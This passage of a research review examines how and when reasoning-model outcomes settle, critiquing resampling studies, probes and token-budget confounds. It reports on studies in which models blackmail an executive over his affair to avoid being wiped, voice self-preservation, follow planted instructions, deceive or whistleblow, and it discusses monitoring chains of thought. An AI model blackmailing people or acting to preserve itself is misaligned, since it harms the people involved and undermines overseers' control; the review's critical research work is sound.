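Ri and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal state at the first token of the reasoning. Within each kind of request, the probes ranked eventual refusals above eventual compliance 84% to 95% of the time. At that point the model has processed the whole request and almost no reasoning, so the probes mostly detect which requests it tends to refuse. This is evidence that V is high for refusals. Calculating V and then D for the requests with mixed outcomes, as Jia and colleagues did for agents, would show how much the early reasoning adds.

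The method of cutting also matters. In a related test in the appendix, the researchers made the model stop reasoning and answer at each cut, and they probably did the same here. If so, the low variance applies to forced answers, not answers given after the model continued reasoning. The two kinds of answer should differ less here than they do for maths. But in the appendix test, most models became more willing to comply as they were allowed more of their reasoning, so some answers did change later.

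Comparing responses with and without reasoning gives a rough limit on the total change. The majority response stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request, so reasoning changed it for 3% to 30%.

In another experiment, researchers searched individual traces for sentences where the reasoning seemed to switch between refusal and compliance. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one switch. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 final responses from just before it and 100 from after it. About three-quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of responses already agreed. Between 71% and 92% of switches made no statistically significant difference to the responses.

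Most apparent changes of mind have no measurable effect on the outcome, but 87% to 98% of those that do have an effect move it in the direction the text suggested. Late changes therefore happen in some traces. Ri and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Yin and colleagues in which poorly aligned reasoning models recognised harmful requests, and an internal score for refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning but dropped sharply near the end. An internal score isn't an outcome curve, but the result is a reason not to assume that every model's refusals settle early.

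### Why a sudden change could occur

A mathematical account of sudden changes comes from research on image generators. Diffusion models create an image by removing noise in many steps, and a feature such as whether an animal is a cat or a dog can appear within a few of them. *Critical windows* (2024) gave these short intervals their name and set out to prove that they exist. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) extended the theory to language models.

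Suppose a model writes stories about cats, dogs or ships. We take a finished cat story, delete the end and let the model write a new ending. If we cut after the cat is mentioned, the new story will almost certainly be about a cat. If we cut earlier, when the text mentions only a pet, it could become a dog story, but not a ship story. The critical window for "cat" lies between these two cuts.

The theorem makes this precise with the total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It has two conditions on the text left after the cut:

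1. Shortened cat stories are nearly indistinguishable from shortened pet stories in general, with a distance of at most ε.
2. Shortened pet stories are nearly always distinguishable from all other stories, with a distance of at least 1 − ε².

Under these conditions, continuing a shortened cat story gives almost the same mix of cats and dogs as writing a new pet story. The two distributions differ by at most

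ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the probability of the other stories divided by the probability of pet stories. If ε is 0.05 and the two groups are equally common, the bound is about 0.085.

In the proof, the first condition means that the prefix contains almost no information about cat versus dog, and continuing from it can't add any. The second means that the model rarely confuses the prefix with the start of a ship story, so the continuation is almost always a pet story.

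This result explains where a transition will be, but not why it should be short. Li and colleagues point out that the two conditions may not hold at any cut, and then the bound is uninformative. For a language model, the result nearly restates the question, because an outcome settles suddenly if the texts leading to different outcomes suddenly become distinguishable. We still have to find out how fast that happens in real traces.

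An outcome can settle gradually. One example treats problem solving as a walk with steps forward and back. The chance of a forward step is 0.5 + Δ in a strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in a weak mode. A single step gives little evidence of which mode the model is in, so the evidence has to build up over many steps. The width of the window in which the outcome settles is proportional to 1/Δ², regardless of the walk's length, so halving Δ makes the window four times as wide.

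A window of 100 steps would look abrupt in a trace of 10,000 steps and gradual in a trace of 144. The hint experiment resembles a case with a small Δ, since the hint seems to shift many choices slightly. A refusal that differs from a compliant reply in its opening words would instead have a large Δ and a narrow window at the start.

To test the theory, Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B fill in five blanks, each with two options, and sampled 10,000 responses. The chance of reproducing the original answers jumped at each blank. This confirms that one text can have several windows, but the format allowed the model to make choices only at the blanks.

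Their test on ordinary problems is more useful. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, cut each response at fixed fractions of its length, and sampled 100 continuations from each cut. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. On competition maths, critical windows appeared in 42.2% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen-2.5-7B.

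These are single traces, and sampling noise would almost never produce a 50-point rise, so large, fast changes do occur. Each may consist of several smaller steps between two cuts, and some may occur where the response states its answer.

Li and colleagues also found that responses with a critical window were 36 to 46 points less accurate on the maths problems, and they link the windows to reasoning failures. A simpler explanation is that wrong answers usually start with a lower probability, so their probability can rise further in one jump, as with the rarer endings in the deception study. Comparing correct and incorrect answers with the same starting probability would show whether any link remains.

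### Different tasks and different units

When an outcome settles depends on the kind of outcome. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the request, so refusal is often largely settled before the reasoning begins. When an agent has to choose between its user's task and a planted instruction, either action is available from the start, and for the Qwen3 models the choice often stays open well into the reasoning. On maths problems, some responses change course within a short stretch, while a misleading hint can act gradually through many small changes. No study tested all of these outcomes with the same models and cuts, so differences in method could explain part of the contrast.

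The same trace can appear to settle gradually or at one point, depending on whether we resample after every token or after every sentence. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a sentence raises the chance of an outcome by 3 percentage points. Resampling after every token shows a gradual rise, but resampling after every sentence shows a single jump of 60 points. Resampling after every sentence can also hide sudden changes, if a large rise and a large fall within one sentence cancel out.

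The rates of jumps reported in different studies aren't comparable because the studies define a jump differently. *Forking Fast* counted jumps above 15 points, Merrill and Srivastava looked for jumps of 30 points at a sentence, and Li and colleagues looked for jumps of 50 points over a fraction of the response. A higher threshold makes jumps rarer, while wider spacing between cuts usually makes them more common.

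Measuring position as a percentage of the trace causes another problem, because where the 30% mark falls depends on the trace's final length. In the agent study, runs that followed the planted instruction tended to reason for longer, so their 30% mark came after more text. Averaging by percentage therefore combines prefixes whose lengths are related to the outcome. Counting tokens from the start avoids this, but short traces then drop out of the average as they finish.

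The point at which an outcome settles can also depend on how "settled" is defined. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of written arithmetic, counts an answer as stable only if forced answers are correct at every later cut. One wrong forced answer at 95% of the trace would put the stable point after 95%, even if every earlier forced answer was correct and every continuation would have reached the correct answer.

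## Does a jump show that the sentence caused the outcome?

When an outcome curve jumps at a sentence, it is natural to say that the sentence caused the outcome. That could mean three different things:

- The probability of the outcome changed after the sentence.
- Replacing the sentence would change the outcome.
- The sentence changed the outcome because of its meaning.

A jump measured with enough continuations shows only that the probability changed. This is a causal comparison, but it compares the sentence with the average of everything the model might have written instead. Suppose that 40% of continuations sampled just before the car seller writes "I'll tell her the gearbox is new" end in a lie, and 100% of those sampled just after it do. If the seller had instead invented a rival buyer, the reply would still have been a lie, so swapping one sentence for the other wouldn't change whether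 the seller lies, despite the 60-point jump.

Deleting the sentence from the finished trace may not change the outcome. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments that altered or removed one step and kept the rest of the trace. The model could often still get the right answer from the other steps, even when the missing step was important.

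Replacing a sentence can also change the outcome for reasons other than its meaning, because the replacement may differ in length, tone or wording. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) explains that, for texts in general, giving people documents at random measures the effect of documents that have some feature, not the effect of the feature itself. *State over Tokens* (2025) goes further and argues that we should understand reasoning tokens as stored state for a computation, whatever they say when read as English. Human readers in Merrill and Srivastava's study recognised a decision in many juncture sentences, but that shows what the sentences mean to people, not which of their features affected the model.

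### Does the meaning matter?

Some evidence suggests that wording matters too. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to traces that had ended correctly, then let the same model continue. Accuracy mostly stayed high. Paraphrasing the reasoning so far lowered it most consistently, and by more than false statements or random characters did. About 15% of sentences in the original traces expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrases, and the models continued at about the same low rate. Traces also became shorter for seven of the nine models.

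The team checked by hand whether 100 paraphrases had the same content as the originals. But a paraphrase that drops "let me check that" arguably loses some meaning as well as style, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two.

A sharper test is to change the content of a step and check whether the model reaches the answer that the new content implies. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models chains of invented facts to look up, two to six links long. They replaced the name the model had written at one step with another name that led, through the facts in the prompt, to a different final answer. Qwen3-4B reached that answer after 88.2% of 873 edits. An edit that only disrupted the reasoning would rarely produce that particular answer, so the model was using the content of the step.

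Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also left the text unchanged and replaced the model's activations at the step with those from a run that contained the other name. This produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the activations at a random position. They conclude that editing text overstates how much the model relies on its stated steps. However, the same technique worked in only 83% of cases when applied to the fact in the prompt, so some of the gap between the two methods could come from failures of the technique. With both methods, the content of most steps affected the answer. The task made this likely because the prompt told the model to write out each lookup, so a sentence of doubt in an ordinary trace may work differently.

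A large jump at one sentence is unlikely to come only from the extra computation that more text gives the model before it answers. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang, 2026) compared shorter and longer traces in which the same model followed the same plan for the same question. Across 25 models, the extra tokens made almost no difference to accuracy for the independently trained reasoning models. Where longer traces did better, the gain was associated with additional checking.

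### When the idea comes back

Replacing a sentence may have little effect even if its meaning matters, because the model can write the same idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues studied this problem in their blackmail scenario, in which the model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a company's email. At 4:53 p.m., Alex learns that Kyle, the new technology chief, will wipe it at 5 p.m., and that Kyle is having an affair.

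Suppose the model blackmails Kyle in 80% of runs where it notes that the affair gives it leverage, and never otherwise. In one trace, this idea appears at sentence 10. The researchers have the model replace that sentence with one that says something different, but the idea appears later in 90% of the continuations. Blackmail falls only from 80% to 72%, so the sentence's counterfactual importance is about 0.02, even though blackmail never happens without the idea.

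A similar problem arises when researchers corrupt a step instead of removing it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports an experiment on ten questions in which the model rewrote everything after the corrupted step. A step scored high if corrupting it usually made a successful trace fail. The average score was only 0.41, evidently because the models often recovered from the damage. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers pruned the steps that mattered least.

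Macar and colleagues measure how persistently an idea returns, which they call its resilience:

1. They cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue.
2. They search the new text for the sentence most similar to the original, using an embedding model.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, they cut again at that sentence and let the model continue from there. If it isn't, they stop.

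The resilience score is the number of times the idea came back. The search covers all the later text, so a sentence near the start of a trace has more chances to be matched than one near the end. Two categories of sentence could therefore differ in resilience just because one tends to come earlier, so a fair comparison would use sentences at similar positions.

The team also defines a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance. It uses the same divergence, but counts a run without the sentence only if nothing similar appears later in that run. In the leverage example, none of the runs that count ends in blackmail, and the score rises from 0.02 to 1.61.

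### Are those continuations comparable?

The stricter score solves one problem but can create another, because the runs in which an idea never returns may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to the idea.

*Methods in causal inference. Part 4* (Bulbulia, 2024) describes the same mistake in experiments on people. Researchers randomly assign participants to two conditions, then exclude those who fail an attention check. If one condition is more interesting, and some personal trait affects both attention and the outcome, the exclusion makes the groups no longer comparable.

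Suppose the sentence about leverage has no effect at all. After the cut, half of the runs turn hostile and half turn cooperative. Hostile runs end in blackmail 80% of the time and cooperative runs never do, so the overall rate is 40% with or without the sentence. But hostile runs naturally talk about leverage more. Say the idea returns in 90% of them and in 10% of the cooperative ones:

| Type of run | Runs out of 1,000 | Idea never returns | Of these, end in blackmail |
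|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 500 | 50 | 40 |
| Cooperative | 500 | 450 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 40 |

Blackmail occurs in 8% of the selected runs, compared with 40% when the sentence is kept. A sentence that makes no difference gets a score of 0.26.

How much this affects the published scores depends on how the team obtained the runs. If they followed every run and resampled only the text from each point where the idea returned, a hostile run would stay in the sample with its earlier text intact, and most of the bias would disappear. The resilience procedure does resample this way, but it limits the number of rounds, and the score uses only runs from which the idea has gone. This excludes runs where the idea kept returning, which are probably the ones that would most often end in blackmail.

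Sentences that state a plan are almost guaranteed a high score. The model normally plans its email before writing it, so a run that never mentions anything like a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat. The score reflects what happens when the model never forms such a plan, but removing one planning sentence could still have little effect.

This kind of selection usually adds a difference between the two groups, and any difference raises the score. It could produce a low score only by cancelling out a real effect, so high scores are more doubtful than low ones.

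### The blackmail results

Macar and colleagues tested two Qwen models, a Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1. They took 20 traces ending in blackmail from each model and drew 100 continuations per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini classified the responses into six strategies, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and sorted the sentences by function.

Self-preservation statements, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was almost zero, between about 0.001 and 0.003. Plans scored higher, and Macar and colleagues said in their 2026 talk that sentences identifying leverage did too.

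The categories differ clearly only on the stricter score, since ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for all of them. The team's explanation, that the ordinary score misses ideas that return, is plausible. But then the only evidence that plans matter more comes from the stricter score, which favours plans by construction.

That objection applies less to the self-preservation result, though the numbers are surprisingly small. If the blackmail rate were near one-half, sampling noise alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.01 with 100 runs in each condition, and more after filtering. An average below that suggests either that almost every run ended the same way with or without the sentence, or that the team pooled runs before computing the score. If blackmail was already nearly certain, a statement about survival could not have made it much more likely.

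The same limit applies to a follow-up test. Macar and colleagues inserted self-preservation statements into the traces and found almost no change in the blackmail rate. All of these traces had ended in blackmail, so for many of them the rate may have had little room to rise.

The labelling rules also blur the categories. The labeller had to tag a plan as self-preservation if it emphasised survival, so the "plans" category includes only plans that don't. The rule should have made self-preservation look more influential, so it doesn't explain the low scores.

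### Does this rule out self-preservation as a motive?

In the abstract for the paper's conference version, Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements are not a meaningful driver of blackmail. This doesn't rule out the motive they express as a driver. Removing "My primary goal is survival" from the trace doesn't remove the reason for writing it, because the prompt still contains the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation implies for the model's "ability to continue pursuing your goals". The model can act on these without repeating them.

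An experiment by Du and colleagues shows that a cue in the prompt can influence the outcome without producing a jump in the curve. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge 100 personal disputes, with and without a cue suggesting that the narrator was not in the wrong. The model agreed with the suggested verdict 37% of the time without the cue and 95% with it. Yet only 15% of the traces written with the cue contained a consequential step, compared with 58% without it. In one example, the curve stayed near 100% throughout, even where the reasoning mentioned the cue. A desire to avoid shutdown could similarly raise the chance of blackmail before the model writes its first sentence.

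Macar and colleagues are more careful in their discussion. They call the result a null finding and accept that a model's internal representations may not match its text. They still consider it evidence against self-preservation, because a model that focuses on survival doesn't then behave differently, but this evidence is weak for the reasons above. A direct test would be to change the prompt, for example by keeping the affair and removing the planned wipe, and measure how often the model still resorts to blackmail.

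The sentences could also be useful warnings without causing the blackmail. If models write about survival mostly in runs that were already likely to end in blackmail, a monitor for such statements would detect those runs, even though deleting the statements would not prevent the outcome.

### Text the model wrote and text from elsewhere

Many earlier experiments on reasoning inserted sentences written by a person or taken from another trace. Macar and colleagues call such text off-policy, meaning the model would probably not have written it at that point. On-policy text is text the model could plausibly have written there.

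The researchers compared off-policy and on-policy insertions by trying to discourage a model from blackmail and, in a second scenario, from whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that raised doubts, ethical concerns, consequences or alternatives, or that called for a pause or questioned the current approach. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's traces in other contexts. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled many next sentences from the model at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

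Off-policy sentences mostly left the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing almost unchanged. On-policy sentences had larger effects, and a few eliminated the behaviour completely. The team also classified the immediate reaction, using only the 128 characters before and after the insertion, and repeated this on maths problems:

| Source of the sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | No effect: maths | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: whistleblowing | Plan changed: maths |
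|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

(In the remaining cases, the model responded to the sentence but kept its plan.)

In the blackmail scenario, all four sources changed the immediate plan about equally often, so the difference in final outcomes must have some other explanation. One explanation is that the model later returns to its original plan. Another is that a changed plan isn't necessarily more ethical. In one example, the inserted sentence is a question about whether this is really the right approach. The model's reasoning then shifts from Kyle's passcode to how to use his affair, which counts as a change of plan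 but does little to discourage blackmail.

In maths, by contrast, resampled sentences had no immediate effect more often than sentences from any other source. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections to maths depend less on context. On-policy text may therefore have an advantage only in certain kinds of task.

The inserted sentences also differ in content. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere. In another trace, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" referred to the model's preceding speculation that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. Some of the on-policy advantage may come from this specificity, which a handwritten sentence could also have. On-policy replacements are also available only where the model sometimes writes such a sentence, and the outcome may already be uncertain at those points.

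### Why models ignore inserted text

In their talk, Macar and colleagues suggested that the model treats off-policy text as "not me" or "not relevant". The evidence favours irrelevance.

Models are poor at recognising tampering. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh et al., 2026) tested four large open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2. The models did no better than chance without a warning that the reasoning might have been altered, and usually only slightly better with one. They detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they located it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but they almost never located a paraphrased or missing step.

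A model can also reject text without recognising it as foreign. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer independent or big-budget games, and inserted reasoning for the option the model normally rejects. In a quarter of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but, when asked, said the inserted text was its own.

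In one trace from von Recum and colleagues, a paragraph about slavery and the American Civil War was inserted in the middle of a maths problem. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that its problem was about a two-digit number, and resumed. Expressions of doubt rose sharply after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. The model still had the prompt and all the earlier reasoning to help it recover, and every model tested could solve these problems.

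Inserted text can sometimes change the outcome, however. When von Recum and colleagues inserted the start of an unrelated line of reasoning into the first tenth of a logic trace, adding "Wait" after it raised the share of problems that the models mostly got right by about 20 percentage points. For most other edits, adding "Wait" helped by less than four points. "Wait" is also off-policy in that the researchers supplied it, but it is a natural thing to write after a digression.

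An edit that has no effect is poor evidence that a sentence was unimportant, since the model may have discarded the edit or restored the original idea. Resampled replacements avoid the artificial wording of such edits, but they can't show what would happen after a sentence the model would never write.

### Many traces, few continuations

All of these experiments resample a few traces many times. Macar and colleagues also drew just one continuation from each sentence of many traces and pooled similar sentences.

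Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. The team used eight résumés on which its answers varied, averaging 46% in favour. Each résumé appeared under four names, stereotypically male or female and Black or White. Qwen3-8B generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, and the team grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning. A cluster's effect is the average change in the share of "yes" answers from just before its sentences to just after them.

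We can learn almost nothing from a single pair of continuations, because the change can only be −1, 0 or 1. Averaging over 2,000 sentences reduces the standard error to about 1.6 percentage points. Most reported effects are around one or two points, so many could be noise.

Sentences noting that the question is only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a "yes" for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 points. This consistency makes the effect more convincing. The sentences probably raise the chance by making clear that the decision isn't about hiring. Mentioning that a candidate was bilingual lowered the chance by 5.9 points, but that result comes from only one résumé.

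The paper also reports that calling the candidate overqualified strongly encouraged a "no", but its detailed results are less consistent. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of a "yes" by 2.7 points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four others. If these small rises are real, they may occur because the measure compares a sentence with what the model would otherwise have written next. Once the model has listed several senior posts, a tentative "maybe" could be milder than the usual next sentence.

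The comparison also distinguishes sentences that cause an outcome from those that only correlate with it. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer.

Pooling assumes that similar sentences have similar effects. In the geometry trace that Du and colleagues examined, one of the two almost identical doubts had no effect and the other had an effect of 42 points. Both would probably fall into the same cluster, which would give an average effect of 21 points. Clustering can also introduce error through overfitting. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) warns that researchers can overfit when they derive categories from a set of texts and then use them to estimate effects in the same texts. Forming the clusters on half of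 the traces and measuring their effects on the other half would guard against this.

Macar and colleagues used the clusters to look for the source of bias between Black female and White male candidates. Sentences that favoured a candidate tended to appear more often for the group the model favoured, but the correlation was only 0.25. In a separate regression, the presence or absence of certain sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions on average. That regression used no resampling, so it can't show whether a sentence changed the decision or reported it.

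## Does the curve measure the prefix, or the problem and the token budget?

A token budget can make an outcome curve jump where nothing changed in the reasoning. Suppose a model always solves a problem and always needs 3,000 tokens. A researcher cuts one of its traces at successive points and allows each continuation 1,000 tokens. Continuations that start before token 2,000 run out of tokens and count as failures, while later ones all succeed. The curve jumps from 0% to 100% at token 2,000, even though the model would have solved the problem from any of the earlier points with enough tokens.

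Bulut encountered this with Ministral-3 3B, a small reasoning model. Some traces seemed to contain a breakthrough partway through when continuations were limited to 1,024 reasoning tokens, but with a limit of 4,096 the model solved the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens.

### Comparing a prefix with a fresh start

Bulut's remedy is a restart control, which compares continuing from a prefix with starting again at the same total number of tokens. For a prefix of t tokens and continuations of up to B tokens, the advantage of the prefix is

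adv(t) = p̂(t; B) − R̂(t + B)

Here p̂(t; B) is the share of continuations that end correctly, and R̂(t + B) is the share of fresh attempts that end correctly with up to t + B tokens each.

Suppose a prefix has 1,024 tokens, and three of four continuations solve the problem within another 1,024. The fair comparison is with fresh attempts of 2,048 tokens, the same total. If three of four fresh attempts also succeed, the prefix's advantage is zero, and the high success rate is not evidence that the prefix helped. If only one of four succeeds, the advantage is 75% − 25%, or 50 percentage points.

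A fresh attempt with a budget of t + B tokens also writes t tokens first and then has B left. If attempts that finish early are counted by their own results, R(t + B) is the average of p(t; B) over all the prefixes the model might have written. The restart control therefore compares one prefix with the model's average prefix of the same length. Across randomly sampled traces, the average advantage has to be zero, however useful the reasoning is.

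This also limits how many prefixes can have a large advantage. If fresh attempts succeed 10% of the time, at most one prefix in eight can have a success rate of 80%, because otherwise the average would be above 10%.

If a study counts the prefix toward one overall token limit, its continuations from the prompt alone already serve as fresh attempts, so it doesn't need separate restarts. The prefix's advantage over a fresh attempt is then p(k) − p(0).

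### One case in 178, and nine wins out of nine

Bulut applied the control to 89 problems from the MATH benchmark with two small models, Ministral-3 3B and Gemma-4 E4B, for a total of 178 cases. Each case had one base trace, with cuts between token 16 and token 8,192. Bulut drew four continuations per cut and added four more at many of the cuts where the results were mixed. For fresh attempts, Bulut set limits of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, ran four attempts at each limit, and interpolated between the limits.

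A prefix counted as having value that fresh computation couldn't match if it met three conditions. At least 75% of continuations had to succeed, both from that prefix and from the next cut. Its success rate had to be at least 50 percentage points higher than that of fresh attempts with the same total length. Fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens had to succeed less than 75% of the time.

| Result | Ministral-3 | Gemma-4 |
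|---|---|---|
| Continuations never reliably reached 75% | 29 | 55 |
| They reached 75% within the first 16 tokens | 17 | 26 |
| Fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens also reached 75% | 33 | 4 |
| Continuations reached 75% only at the last cut | 8 | 0 |
| They reached 75%, but the advantage was too small | 2 | 3 |
| Fresh computation couldn't match the prefix | 0 | 1 |

Only one of the 178 cases met the conditions, but most had little chance of meeting them. In 84 cases, continuations never succeeded reliably, and in 43 they succeeded reliably almost immediately. Another eight couldn't qualify because there was no later cut to confirm the result. The table is good evidence that many apparent breakthroughs came from the token limit, but weaker evidence that valuable prefixes are rare.

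Even the one positive case is uncertain. At token 896, continuations from the prefix succeeded 75 percentage points more often than fresh attempts, but there were only four of each. If both true rates were 50%, a gap that large would appear about one time in thirty. Success also had to continue at the next cut, which makes a fluke less likely, but Bulut still goes too far in calling the case an existence proof.

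The other main result seems to point the opposite way. Bulut took 13 Ministral-3 traces that had reached 75% only at their last cut. In the nine where fresh attempts covered the same total number of tokens, continuing always beat restarting, by a median of 31 points. The other four needed fresh attempts of 9,216 tokens, which Bulut hadn't run. Compared with fresh attempts of 8,192 tokens, continuing did better in two and tied in two.

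The two results are compatible because they concern different things. Suppose continuing from a 3,000-token prefix for another 1,000 tokens succeeds 80% of the time, while fresh attempts succeed 50% of the time with 4,000 tokens and 80% with 8,000. The prefix helps by saving about 4,000 tokens, but a model without it can reach the same success rate by using more tokens. Most of the 13 prefixes were like this. In 11 cases, fresh attempts reached a 75% success rate at the largest token limit tested, and in nine they matched the prefix's own success rate. Bulut calls this compression, meaning that the prefix gives the same success rate with fewer tokens.

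But we should expect the prefixes to win these comparisons, because Bulut selected them for having at least six of eight continuations succeed. That made them better than the model's average prefix almost by definition. The nine wins show that some prefixes are better than others, but not that continuing is generally better than restarting.

Bulut also writes that the sharp transitions found in other studies mark states that a model can almost always reach from scratch with the same total number of tokens. The nine comparisons don't support this, because fresh attempts succeeded less often with the same number of tokens. The claim holds only if the fresh attempts can use more tokens.

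A token limit distorts the curve more for some models than for others. On the 49 problems added last, excluding those solved almost at once, the share that Ministral-3 could solve from scratch rose from 0% with a limit of 1,024 tokens to 19% with 2,048, 45% with 4,096 and 79% with 8,192. Gemma-4's share stayed between 10% and 12%. A short limit on continuations would therefore produce many false breakthroughs in Ministral-3 and few in Gemma-4.

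### Recognising a hard problem

Probes that predict early in a trace whether the answer will be correct have another confound, because they can score well just by detecting which problems are hard.

Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 90% of runs and a hard one in 10%, and we sample equally many runs of each. A predictor that looks only at the problem gives every run of the easy one a high score and every run of the hard one a low score. To find its AUROC, we compare pairs of one correct and one incorrect run, counting ties as half:

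- In 81% of such pairs, the correct run is from the easy problem and the incorrect run from the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 1%, it is the other way round and the ranking is wrong.
- In 18%, both runs are from the same problem and the scores tie.

The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90. This looks excellent, but the predictor can't tell two attempts at the same problem apart.

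Bulut separates the two kinds of pairs with the formula

AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

where λ is the fraction of pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, the within-problem AUROC is 0.5 and the between-problem AUROC is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. Many studies sample only one run per problem. Then λ is zero, and the pooled score can't show whether the probe has learned anything about the individual attempt.

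In 2025, David reported a probe that predicted correctness after four tokens of reasoning with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut closely reconstructed this result using a public set of 128 maths problems with 256 attempts each by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and found a pooled AUROC of 0.849 at the fourth token. On the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect attempts to compare, the same probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed close to 0.5 at all ten positions tested, up to token 512.

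The pooled score also fell to about 0.56 by token 32, which suggests that the probe was picking up information about the question that was still present in the activations near the start and then faded. If the probe had been detecting how well the attempt was going, its score should have improved as the model wrote more.

Problem difficulty alone can match most published probe scores for predicting whether a solution is correct. Bulut predicted the correctness of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions using only whether other attempts at the same problem had succeeded, without reading the question or the trace. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for probes.

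Despite the within-problem result, single attempts are predictable on some problems. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, three of the probes had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 at the fourth token. On two of those three problems, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered with hardly any reasoning, which a probe could detect early. But the three problems contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

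Bulut's other test, on the original 89 problems, is less informative. Adding measurements from the first 512 tokens to a description of the problem raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.05 to +0.17, so the result is compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one.

### Which claims are affected?

The difficulty confound weakens claims that a probe can predict from the opening tokens whether a particular attempt will succeed, unless the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. The probe may have detected how hard the problem is. The same confound applies to other outcomes. For example, a probe that predicts a tool call before any reasoning may have detected that the request needs a tool.

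Such a probe may still correctly show that the outcome is settled early. If the model refuses a request in 99% of runs, the outcome is settled before the reasoning starts, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to the first part of the reasoning. Jia and colleagues avoid this mistake by splitting the variance into the part fixed by the starting point and the part added by the reasoning.

Problem difficulty can't explain a jump within a single outcome curve, because the problem is the same at every cut. This applies to the jumps that Merrill and Srivastava found in deceptive traces and to the rise at sentence 13 of the base-16 problem. A fixed token limit on each continuation could still affect a single curve, but only if a substantial share of the continuations reach it.

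High success rates from very short prefixes, such as those Wang and Zhu found, remain hard to interpret because the model may have solved the problem again.

### Evidence that prefixes carry content

Some curves move in ways that neither confound can explain. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the probability of a correct answer given a partial trace its "potential", which is p(k) for correct answers. They estimated it with 128 continuations per cut and counted the prefix toward a 32,000-token limit, so later cuts had no advantage in total length.

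In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B had to find the smallest sphere that could hold any box of a certain kind. The potential fell when the model tried an inequality that gave too loose a bound. It rose when the model identified that two sides of the box had to be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The problem and the total token limit stayed the same throughout, so these changes must have come from the text of the prefix.

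Other traces ended correctly even though their curve was flat. Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length about one problem and then answered 80, which was right but didn't follow from its work. The potential stayed low until the answer, and the model wrote that it was guessing. On a set of competition problems, 20% of correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B had such a late rise, compared with none from Qwen3-32B.

Between 36% and 62% of correct traces on those problems had a sharp rise, depending on the model. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. But they used only about 15 cuts per trace for these statistics, so a rise between two cuts could be the sum of many small ones. They also say the frequent falls go against their theorem that the potential rises along correct traces. But when traces are selected by their ending, only the average potential has to rise.

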